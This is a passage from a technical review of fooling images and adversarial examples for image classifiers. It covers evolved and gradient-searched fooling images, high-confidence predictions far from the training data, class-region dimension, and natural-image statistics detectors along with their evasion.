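Training on photographs doesn't stop a classifier from giving confident labels to other arrays of pixels, but the blindness argument doesn't establish which arrays or how many. Researchers can investigate this with fooling images, which they make by starting from something other than a photograph and changing it until the network's score for some class is high. Each fooling image is therefore a sample of what the network accepts. Different search methods produce very different samples, and much of the disagreement about fooling images is about how much the search method shaped the results.

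### Static, patterns and gradients

Nguyen and colleagues searched for fooling images in three ways. Two used evolution and kept one champion image for each of the network's classes. A mutated copy of one champion can replace the champion of any class for which it scores higher. These two methods need only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

In the raw-pixel version, an image is a list of numbers, three for each of 256 × 256 pixels. The numbers start as uniform noise and mutate independently. In the version with regular patterns, evolution changes a small auxiliary network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. This network's units compute functions such as sines and Gaussians, so its images tend to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used the same encoding to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked. Nguyen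 and colleagues had hoped that evolution would produce such pictures here too.

It produced confident labels instead. For a network trained on MNIST digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like handwriting. For AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the two versions came apart:

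| Input to AlexNet | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved raw pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Evolved regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| Validation photographs, all | – | 60.3% |
| Validation photographs, correctly labelled | – | 86.7% |

Raw-pixel images reached at least 99% confidence for 45 classes, but the network was as confident about the typical regular-pattern image as about a photograph it classifies correctly.

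This result suggests that networks are not fooled only by noise. The regular patterns, which have smooth areas and sharp edges as photographs do, scored far higher than static in a quarter as many generations. If the absence of photographic statistics produced high confidence, static should have scored high most easily, because it lacks even the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Many of the patterns also contain something specific to their class: the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Patterns that evolved for three kinds of lizard resembled one another.

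When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the network's confidence often dropped slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They infer that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure. A picture of many buttons with no remote control around them has an unnatural arrangement, which neither the power spectrum nor the correlation between neighbouring pixels measures.

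However, the low median for raw pixels mostly reflects the difficulty of the search. An image has 196,608 independent numbers, and random mutations rarely change many of them in a coordinated way. The third search started from the average ImageNet image plus very faint noise and followed the gradient of the class probability. It reached a probability of 99.99% with images that were mostly unrecognisable. AlexNet therefore also accepts irregular images, but evolution was poor at finding them.

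The fooling patterns also partly carry over between architectures. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet's label on 20.7% of the patterns evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would agree 0.1% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of three networks with different architectures, evolution still found images that received at least 90% confidence for 231 classes. Networks with different architectures can't share their initial random weights, so the agreement between them must come from what they learned or from what convolutional networks have in common.

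### Confidence far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network can be highly confident about inputs deep inside a class region, far from any photograph. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this almost always happens with ReLU networks, the most common kind.

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many combinations of on and off units, and the inputs that share a combination form a convex region. Now take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The path is a straight line, so it can't leave a convex region and later return to it. After a finite number of crossings it stays in one region for good, and there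 the score of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x takes the lead, and its lead grows in proportion to α. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so the leader's probability approaches 1. With two classes, slopes that differ by 0.5 and no constants, the leader has a probability of 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.993 at α = 10. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same v_k in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

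The proof uses no property of the training images, so a ReLU network trained on photographs, on static or on both would still become confident on inputs far enough from them. Some other models, such as radial basis function networks, don't. These networks sum functions that peak at the training examples, and far from all the examples their class probabilities become nearly equal.

Hein and colleagues point out, though, that image pixels have values between 0 and 1, and the theorem does not cover what happens within that range. They therefore scaled up uniform noise until a network gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Scaling pushed values above 1, but when they clipped these back to the permitted range, each ordinary network still gave more than 95% confidence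 to at least 98.7% of the results. At a factor of 8.1, clipping turns about 88% of the values in uniform noise into full brightness, so the resulting pictures are mostly white with scattered specks.

Noise without any scaling gave mixed results. Hein and colleagues smoothed the noise to add low frequencies and stretched its contrast. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on this noise was 82.5%, which was lower than its 94.9% on its own test photographs but higher than its 76.4% on photographs of other kinds of object. The MNIST network's average was only 46.3%. When Hein and colleagues let an attacker change each pixel of the noise by up to 0.3, the average confidence rose to 100%, after rounding, for every ordinary network. The altered noise still contained no visible digit or object. All these networks had been trained with an L2 penalty, which shrinks leftover random weights, but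 the penalty did not prevent the high confidence.

### How much of image space one class takes up

If some confident input lies close to most arrays of noise, then a class region must extend through much of image space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

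PM = {x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c|x) > p₀}.

D is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and p₀ is usually 0.9. To draw a sample from this set, they started with uniform noise, then repeatedly took a step along the gradient of log p(c|x) and clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1 until the confidence exceeded p₀. They collected up to a million samples for a class.

They then estimated a dimension from the samples. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix. The participation ratio is

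d_PR = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ².

If 100 directions have equal variance, the ratio is 100, but if one has variance 1 and the other 99 have variance 0.01, it is only 3.9. Salvatore and colleagues also estimated dimension by dividing each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest one. In a space of d dimensions, the median of this quotient is 2^(1/d), or 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500, so a median closer to 1 indicates a higher dimension. The method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, and with fewer it underestimates d.

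| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-sized images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

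The nearest-neighbour estimates support the same conclusion, giving at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign to a class exponentially many inputs that people would not put there. They call this exponential misalignment and propose that it causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space comes close to every photograph.

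CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. It scores an image against a text by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as part of a prompt's perceptual manifold if the similarity was at least 0.6. For a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", suitable photographs score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25. The threshold therefore excludes ordinary photographs and admits only images that score much higher than those CLIP would match with "cat" in normal use. They also tried the nonsense prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its perceptual manifold had as many dimensions as those of the real descriptions, and the samples for both looked like noise. The dimension evidently doesn't depend on whether CLIP has learned a concept for the text.

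### A formula for the distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues worked out a toy model. The class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre, and the task is to find its average distance from a random image. Each coordinate of the image and of the centre has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference has variance 1/6. In the D − d directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid, nothing makes up for that difference. In the other d directions, the difference has a length close to √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers some of it. The expected squared distance is about

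(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

Salvatore and colleagues draw the semi-axes uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With D = 3,072, a 10-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of 3,062/6, or about 510, nearly the same as the 512 between two random images. If the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero and the squared distance is (√(3,072/6) − 19.3)², or about 11. Salvatore and colleagues give a value of about 50, which the formula doesn't reproduce with these axes, but both values are far below 510.

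The fall in distance depends on the ellipsoid's size as much as on its dimension. With R = 1, an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions would still be at a squared distance of about 468. The toy model also doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is a change of 8/255 per pixel value, so the squared length of the whole perturbation is at most 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.0, well below 11.

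Real networks showed the predicted trend. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness and measured how far gradient ascent had to move a noise image before it entered the class. The average squared distance was close to zero for the least robust networks and about 600 for the networks with the lowest-dimensional classes. Robust accuracy rose as the dimension fell, and the pattern was similar on ImageNet. None of the networks had been trained to reduce this dimension.

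### What the starting noise contributes

Uniform noise already has nearly the maximum participation ratio. For N noise samples in D dimensions, the ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, that is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for the standard networks. This agreement is expected if gradient ascent changes each noise image only slightly. For CIFAR-10, the total variance of the noise is 3,072/12 = 256, so a change with a squared length of one or two hardly affects it. The dimension measured for standard networks is therefore essentially that of the noise images the ascent started from.

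By the same reasoning, sampling a standard network's "cat" region starting from photographs of other objects would produce slightly altered photographs, with a participation ratio close to that of photographs. The figure of 3,060 describes only the part of the region near noise. Strictly, every region has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust, because the confidence p(c|x) changes continuously with x. If an image gets 95%, everything in a small ball around it gets more than 90%. Both estimates therefore measure how widely the samples spread, not the region's dimension.

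The figure of 10 for photographs has a similar weakness, because the participation ratio depends strongly on the power spectrum. Over 3,072 components, the ratio is about 45 if the eigenvalues fall as 1/i, as they do under an exact 1/f² law, and 5.5 if they fall as 1/i^1.5. Random-phase noise with the same spectrum as photographs would have the same low ratio, even though it fills every dimension. The nearest-neighbour estimate of 20 is better evidence that photographs occupy a thin region.

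The claim about distance holds up better. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the ascent towards the "truck" class, starting from photographs of other things. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and the networks with long distances from noise also had long distances from photographs. Almost any starting image, natural or not, has an image very close to it that a standard network classifies as a truck. This is surprising, but it restates the existence of adversarial examples more than it explains them.

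It also makes the correlation with dimension less informative than it seems. A longer ascent replaces more of the original noise, so the measured dimension can fall just because the distance has risen. The fixed threshold of 90% confidence adds to this because it is unusually high for robust networks, which typically assign only 60–70% confidence to CIFAR-10 test photographs that they label correctly.

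Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on faint but predictive features could not by itself explain why the whole class region shrinks in robust networks. But this small-signal account does predict longer distances. If training lowers the large weights on fine detail, gradient ascent has to change any starting image more, and with coarser patterns, before the score rises. The ignored-direction account makes the same prediction if training removes leftover weights, so the measurements do not distinguish between the two accounts.

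The power spectra are more revealing, at least for robust networks. Samples from standard networks have a flat spectrum, but so does the uniform noise they started from. Samples from robust networks have a spectrum that falls with frequency, more steeply for the more robust ones, though none falls as steeply as the 1/f² of photographs. Since the starting noise is flat, this slope must come from the network's gradient. But the principal components of these samples match those of photographs barely better than chance.

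A few of the samples that Salvatore and colleagues show are recognisable. Starting from noise, the search produced a horse, a dog and a deer for a network with 71% robust accuracy, and a dog and a horse for one with 60%. For a network with 43%, every image still looked like noise. The recognisable classes were among those with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 307. These images were few and judged by eye, but the search had no term that rewarded natural appearance.

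### Giving the search a natural-image prior

With a standard network, researchers have to add that term themselves. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y).

A search for fooling images maximises only the first term on the right. If the network has learned what lions look like and lacks only p(x), then adding even a rough natural-image prior to the search should make it produce pictures of lions.

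Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, start from the premise that a discriminative network is "unspecified" outside the domain of natural images. They look for an image x that minimises

R_α(x) + R_TV(x) + C·ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀).

Φ(x) is the network's internal response to x, Φ₀ is a target response, ℓ measures the mismatch between them and C sets the weight of that mismatch. R_α penalises extreme pixel values. R_TV, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. If the differences are squared, a wave with amplitude a and k cycles across N pixels has a penalty proportional to 4a² sin²(πk/N), which is close to a²(2πk/N)² for low k. A Gaussian prior with variance v penalises the same wave by a²/(2v). At low k, the two penalties match if v is proportional to 1/k², so penalising squared differences amounts to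 using a prior that follows the 1/f² law.

With such a prior, Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed recognisable images from the responses of several layers, even from the 1,000 numbers in a network's last layer. They also adopted jitter, a technique from Google engineers that shifts the image by a random amount during the search. Jitter discourages patterns that work only in one exact position, and larger, crisper structures appear. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that tiny perturbations can change a network's output completely, even though its responses retain enough information to rebuild a photograph. They suggest that both can be true because adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images.

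Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, put the prior into the search procedure. After each gradient step they apply an operation r that makes the image a little more regular:

x ← r(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x),

where aᵢ is the activation of the unit they want to maximise and η is the step size. The operation shrinks all pixel values slightly, blurs the image, or sets pixels to zero if they are faint or contribute little to the activation. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and selected four. The resulting pictures are far from photorealistic, but in nearly every case they could guess the class from a set of them.

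Yosinski and colleagues suggest that a network's weights do to some extent encode a jaguar's four legs, whereas people had often explained fooling images by saying that a discriminative network learns the spots and ignores the legs. Some of the optimised images have structure spanning over 100 pixels, such as the body of a beetle, which neither blurring nor shrinking could have supplied. They also suggest that earlier searches failed because they used priors that were too weak.

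Yosinski and colleagues also tentatively explain why a strong prior is necessary. In AlexNet's first layer, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90 on photographs, while the five with the highest averaged 5.4. This 17-fold difference probably arises because photographs have less power at high frequencies. For fine detail to influence the next layer as much as coarse detail does, its connections need larger weights. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those weights, so the search fills the image with high frequencies. This explanation is close to the small-signal account, in which large weights compensate for faint signals, but Yosinski and colleagues inferred the weights from the activations and did not report measuring them.

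The inputs that a network scores highest for a class are not the ones that look most like it, and making images look more natural makes high scores harder to reach. When Nguyen and colleagues added decay and stronger blurring to their gradient search, some images became clearer, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.

Learned priors give more realistic pictures than blurring does. A generator network trained on photographs turns a short list of numbers into an image. A search can adjust this list instead of the pixels, so that every candidate looks roughly natural. The VQGAN-CLIP system of 2022 does this and uses CLIP to score the candidates. Its results are weaker evidence of what the classifier has learned, because the generator has separately learned what objects look like.

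Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, avoid that problem, since nothing in their method has learned to generate images. They write the image as a sum of components at many resolutions,

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ)),

where Pᵣ is a grid of r × r colour values, r runs from 1 to 224, and tanh keeps the result in the permitted range. They adjust all the grids at once so that the image's CLIP vector aligns with that of a text, averaging over three CLIP models. At each of 100 steps they apply 32 random shifts with added noise. The results include recognisable volcanoes, views of Cambridge at night and national flags. Optimising pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. With the shifts, noise and several models, some structure appeared, and only the multi-resolution sum produced coherent pictures.

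The power spectrum of the generated image they analysed falls with a slope of about −2. Fort and Whitaker take this as evidence that their prior guides the search towards natural images. A rough calculation suggests that the sum over resolutions produces the slope almost by itself. One cell of the r × r grid covers (224/r)² pixels, so it collects the gradient from all of them and passes its change back to all of them. A wave with f cycles across the image fits only into grids with r above about 2f. If every resolution is present, one gradient step therefore enlarges this wave by roughly

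Σᵣ (224/r)² ≈ 224² · (1/(2f) − 1/224), for r from 2f to 224,

which is nearly proportional to 1/f at low frequencies. A gradient of equal strength at every frequency would thus produce an image whose amplitudes fall as 1/f and whose power falls as 1/f², whatever the text.

So the layout of the pictures is evidence of what CLIP has learned, but their spectrum is not. Random-phase noise with the same spectrum shows no volcano. The mountain under the plume must come from CLIP, because no other part of the method has processed photographs.

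The evidence is a set of example pictures, without benchmark scores or ratings by independent viewers. Fort and Whitaker steered the results with extra prompts, such as a negative weight on "Optical Character Recognition" to avoid images that spelled out the answer in letters. They also found that some CLIP models made very poor generators, for no obvious reason. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and text describes far more of a scene than a single class label does, so its success may not carry over to an ordinary classifier.

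### Different routes to the same score

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that standard networks process optimised visualisations very differently from photographs on the way to the output. This suggests that p(x) isn't the only thing missing, because if it were, a network should respond to a good visualisation of a lion much as it responds to a photograph of one. The researchers also built circuits into a network that made its visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how it handled natural images.

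This weakens the inference from recognisable pictures but does not overturn it. A picture of a beetle still requires information about beetles, and a prior based on blurring has none, so that information must come from the network. But it may not be what decides the label when the network classifies a photograph. Neither a high output score nor a picture that looks right to a person constrains the layers in between, so the search can settle on any route through them that raises the score. The handmade priors may also be too weak, as Yosinski and colleagues said of the priors before theirs. In that case, the different route would result from remaining unnatural detail that people overlook, and a better p(x) might remove it.

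The robust networks in Salvatore and colleagues' study also suggest that a discriminative model can come to favour natural-looking changes without representing p(x) separately. Following their gradients turned noise into a few recognisable animals without any prior on the image. Making a network robust changes p(y|x) itself, and therefore which inputs the network accepts, while adding a prior to the search only affects which accepted inputs we find.

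## Do small adversarial perturbations disturb the measurable statistics of a photograph?

The perturbation in an adversarial example is too small for people to notice, so any departure from natural-image statistics must be faint. Starting in 2016, several teams nevertheless reported measuring such a departure. They built detectors, programs that compute a statistic of an image and flag the image as adversarial if the value is unusual. If adversarial examples fool networks because they lie outside the region of image space that photographs occupy, these detectors should keep working even when the attacker knows about them.

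### Low-ranked principal components

Photographs vary little along their low-ranked principal components, so even a small change there may stand out. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on this idea. They compute the covariance matrix of the training images and factor it as C = UΣUᵀ, where the columns uⱼ of U are the principal components and Σ holds their variances λⱼ. After subtracting the average image, they whiten each image x:

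z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀx, or, for a single component, zⱼ = (uⱼ·x)/√λⱼ.

Across clean images, every zⱼ has a variance of 1. A perturbation δ adds (uⱼ·δ)/√λⱼ to zⱼ. Under the 1/f² law, √λⱼ falls as 1/f, so whitening magnifies a change at 64 cycles per image 64 times as much as an equal change at one cycle per image.

The detector uses only the variance of the last entries of z within one image. These entries start at the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, the 700th of 784 for MNIST, and the 10,000th of 12,288 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. Against the fast gradient sign method with a step of 10/255 per pixel, the AUROC was 100% on all three datasets. Against an attack that takes many smaller steps, it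 was 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also searched for adversarial examples whose variance stayed within one standard deviation of the clean average. They found none for MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. These failures suggested that the trace was hard to avoid, but they may only mean that the search was weak.

### Locally normalised pixels

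Engineers who grade the quality of compressed or noisy pictures use a different set of measurements, called natural scene statistics. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, applied them to adversarial examples. They normalise each pixel by its surroundings:

Î(i, j) = (I(i, j) − μ(i, j)) / (σ(i, j) + c),

where μ and σ are the weighted mean and standard deviation of brightness in a 7 × 7 window and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ruderman and Bialek had used a similar normalisation to remove most of the heavy tails from their woodland images, and a clean photograph accordingly gives values close to a bell curve.

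A perturbation might disturb this curve, and the change is easiest to detect in the smooth parts of a picture. In a patch of clear sky, for example, brightness might have a standard deviation of 1 grey level out of 255. If an attack moves every pixel up or down by 8 levels, with the signs well mixed, σ rises to about √(1 + 64) ≈ 8, and the normalised values gather near +1 and −1 instead of around 0. In a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 30, the same attack shifts the normalised values by only about 8/30 ≈ 0.27.

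Kherchouche and colleagues fit a generalised Gaussian, whose density is proportional to exp(−(|x|/α)^β), to the normalised values. The width depends on α, and β sets the shape, with 2 giving a bell curve and 1 giving exponential tails. They also multiply each value by its neighbour in four directions and fit a four-parameter asymmetric version of the curve to each set of products. The fits give 18 parameters per image, which they pass to a support vector machine.

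For each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, Kherchouche and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 adversarial ones from projected gradient descent, a strong many-step attack. The detector caught every successful adversarial example from this attack and from the fast gradient sign method. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught all the successful examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 98% on Tiny-ImageNet. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean images. The attacks used full access to the classifier, but the researchers report none designed to target the 18 numbers the detector uses.

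### Outputs of convolutional filters

Statistics can also come from inside the network. A convolutional layer with K filters turns an image into K maps, one for each filter, so every position p has a list zₚ of K responses. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, treat the n positions in one image as n samples from a distribution. They compute the principal components wₖ of the responses to clean images, the average response e, and the standard deviation σₖ along each component. Their main statistic is the average size of the normalised responses,

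sₖ = (1/n) Σₚ |wₖ·(zₚ − e)| / σₖ.

They add the minimum, maximum and quartiles for each filter. A chain of classifiers examines the layers in order. Each classifier releases the images that look clearly normal and passes the rest to the next one, together with statistics from the next layer.

Li and Li trained a detector chain on 45,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 2,000 adversarial ones made with an early optimisation-based attack that produces confident errors. On new images, it was 83.4% accurate for AlexNet, with an AUROC of 90.7%, and 90.7% accurate for VGG-16, a deeper network. Although its adversarial training images were all altered photographs, the AlexNet detector also recognised more than 96% of 5,000 evolved fooling images, with no false alarms. The fooling images differed greatly from clean photographs in their first-layer statistics, whereas the altered photographs differed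 only slightly.

Li and Li also examined a later layer of VGG-16. Along its last 1,000 to 1,500 principal components, some adversarial examples lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average. A detector that used only these components easily exceeded 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because the components contribute almost nothing to the network's answer, so an attacker who knew about the detector could bring these values back to normal and still cause a wrong answer.

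### Ten detectors re-examined

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the two from 2016. They first used a stronger attack that was not tailored to the detectors, and six of the ten performed much worse than their inventors had reported. When they tailored the attack to each detector, it evaded all ten.

Some of the signals came from the dataset. Because the borders of MNIST digits are blank, the last 74 principal components, which consist mostly of border pixels, hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Whitening therefore magnifies changes in those components by a factor of at least 10¹⁵ relative to the images' overall spread. This explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel found adversarial digits more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Their detector had picked up changes to border pixels,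 which an attacker does not need to alter.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference in the principal components, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported almost perfect detection. The size of the perturbations probably accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Typical Euclidean length | Detection by low-ranked components |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, Hendrycks and Gimpel | about 2.2 | AUROC 100% |
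| Many small steps, Hendrycks and Gimpel | about 0.43 | AUROC 92.8% |
| Stronger attack, Carlini and Wagner | about 0.17 | no detectable difference |

The first length comes from changing each of 3,072 values by 10/255. The trace depends on the squared length, which is about 165 times smaller in the last row than in the first. The comparison is rough because the networks also differed, but the fast gradient sign method evidently makes a much larger change than is needed to cause the error.

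Another detector measured how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it gave 80% of adversarial examples a higher likelihood than the original photographs. A statistical test that compares whole sets of images found no difference between clean and adversarial images, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

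Li and Li's filter statistics also lost most of their value. At the first layer, they detected 56% of the stronger attack's CIFAR-10 examples but also flagged 40% of clean images. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method because Carlini and Wagner didn't repeat this test on ImageNet, and averages are noisier for small images, which have fewer positions to average over.

Evading a detector usually required a larger perturbation. On MNIST, evading the detector based on the last hidden layer raised the average length of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, and people could begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10, the detector that forced the largest increase measured how much the network's output varied when random units were switched off. Evading it made the perturbation about five times longer, but the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property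 separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

### Detectors since 2025

Hand-designed statistics still catch ordinary attacks. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces an image to 51 numbers: nine describe its frequency spectrum, 39 its brightness gradients, two its edges and texture, and one its distance from a reference set of normal images. Small classifiers trained on these numbers detected attacks with 97.8% to 99.85% accuracy when the training and test attacks matched, and 86% to 99.6% accuracy on individual attacks they had not seen. Larger changes were easier to detect. For images made to provoke harmful answers from models that process both pictures and text, accuracy rose from 86.8% when each pixel could change by at most 16/255 to 98.2% when there was no limit.

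Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to show that perturbations must shift the 51 numbers, but it proves only that the total shift is at least as large as the shift in two of them. Both of those shifts may be zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any change. They also report no attack designed to keep the numbers normal.

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) presents a detector based on the strength of brightness gradients. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could bring this statistic close to its value in clean images, but the attack would then succeed less often or need a larger perturbation budget. Projected gradient descent already disturbs brightness gradients less than the fast gradient sign method does, yet it succeeds more often.

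In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested four existing kinds of detector against attacks that target the detector directly. Two use the classifier's output scores and two use its internal activations. With each set to flag about 5% of clean images, the detectors caught between 0% and 2.4% of the adversarial examples. For the detector that measures distance from typical activations, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.55%, whereas guessing would give 50%. This detector nearly always rated the adversarial examples as more normal than genuine photographs.

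### A trace is not a cause

Perturbations from ordinary attacks often measurably disturb the statistics of a photograph. This disturbance explains the network's error only if it causes that error, which it does not if an attack can succeed without it.

White noise of the same length as an adversarial perturbation also adds variance to the low-ranked components, often more than the perturbation does, but it usually doesn't change the network's answer. Disturbing these components is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an error.

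A more direct test is to remove the low-ranked components from the classifier's input. Carlini and Wagner did this with MNIST while re-examining a defence that keeps only the leading components. For a fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel, keeping only 25 of the 784 components nearly tripled the perturbation needed to fool it. So the discarded components had made this network easier to attack. Even without them, though, it was less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Projecting the images onto the leading components before giving them to a convolutional network didn't improve its robustness at all.

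This difference fits the ignored-direction account. A fully connected network can keep its random initial weights on the blank border, but a convolutional network uses the same filters at the border and in the middle, so training on the digits changes them. Convolutional networks don't get the benefit that fully connected ones do, so leftover weights on low-ranked components can't be the main source of their vulnerability, at least on digits. The attacks that succeed against convolutional networks use components along which the digits vary.

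The extra perturbation length needed to evade a detector also helps show where the vulnerability comes from. An attacker who doesn't have to evade a detector can use the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If that perturbation lies partly along directions in which photographs vary little, it leaves a measurable trace there. When a detector rules it out, the attacker needs a larger perturbation, and how much larger depends on the smallest one that still causes an error without being detected. The low-variance directions can therefore add to the vulnerability without being its only source.

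### Could a richer statistic separate the two?

The failure of some hand-made statistics doesn't show that adversarial examples are natural images. An image can match photographs in 18 or 51 measurements and still differ from them in ways nobody measured. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already argued that an attacker can fool any narrow measure, but perhaps not a combination of several strong ones.

By a rough count, constraining an attacker would probably take many more measurements. For small changes, keeping 51 smooth statistics constant rules out at most 51 of the 3,072 directions open to an attacker on CIFAR-10. If the network's gradient has no special alignment with the excluded directions, this removes about 51/3,072, or 1.7%, of the gradient's squared length. Statistics that align with the gradient would remove more, but larger images give the attacker even more directions.

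*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims to give the first theoretical guarantee that adversarial perturbations create unavoidable inconsistencies between different representations of an image. To be useful, a detector with this guarantee must also tolerate harmless changes of the same size, such as camera noise. Otherwise it would flag changed images even when the classifier still labels them correctly.

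Even p(x) itself, the richest possible statistic, can fail to reveal a perturbation. In the earlier example with one coarse and one fine feature, an attacker moves an average image of the positive class to the decision boundary by changing only the fine feature. Under the exact distribution, the altered image is about a quarter as probable as the original. A detector that flags it by its probability would also reject roughly 20% of unaltered images, because they are at least as improbable.

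The two classes in this example overlap, but real classes may overlap much less. If photographs practically never combine the outline of a lion with the faint details of a library, p(x) would be very low for an image that does. But to detect this mismatch, the detector has to recognise the lion from its outline alone, and a classifier that could do so would not have made the error. Approximating p(x) with a learned generative model raises further problems.

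Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr showing that a reliable detector of adversarial examples can be used to build a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large. Suppose the detector accepts every genuine photograph, and an existing classifier correctly labels every accepted input within ε of one. If an attacker changes a photograph by at most ε/2, a defender can classify the altered image by searching everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the original photograph is in that region. Any input it finds is within ε of the original, so the classifier labels it correctly. The search may, however, take an impractical amount of computation.

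The detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose is itself close to a robust classifier. A second network, which they call a verifier, starts as a copy of the first and then undergoes adversarial training. It raises an alarm when it gives little probability to the first network's answer. With about 5% false alarms, it caught the following shares of adversarial examples aimed at it:

| Dataset | Best of the four older detectors, up to 8/255 per pixel | Verifier, up to 8/255 per pixel | Verifier, Euclidean length up to 3 |
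|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.4% | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 0.2% | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The improvement came from training on attacks. Without this training, the verifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%. The training also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 93.4% for the original network to 85.7% for the verifier.

The last column depends partly on image size. The verifier trained only on changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. For the small images in the first two datasets, such changes have a Euclidean length of at most 1.7, so a limit of 3 let the attacker make longer changes than any allowed in training. For STL-10 photographs, which are 96 pixels wide and high, changes of up to 8/255 per pixel can reach a length of 5.2, which is above the attacker's limit of 3.

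## Are adversarial perturbations mainly high-frequency?

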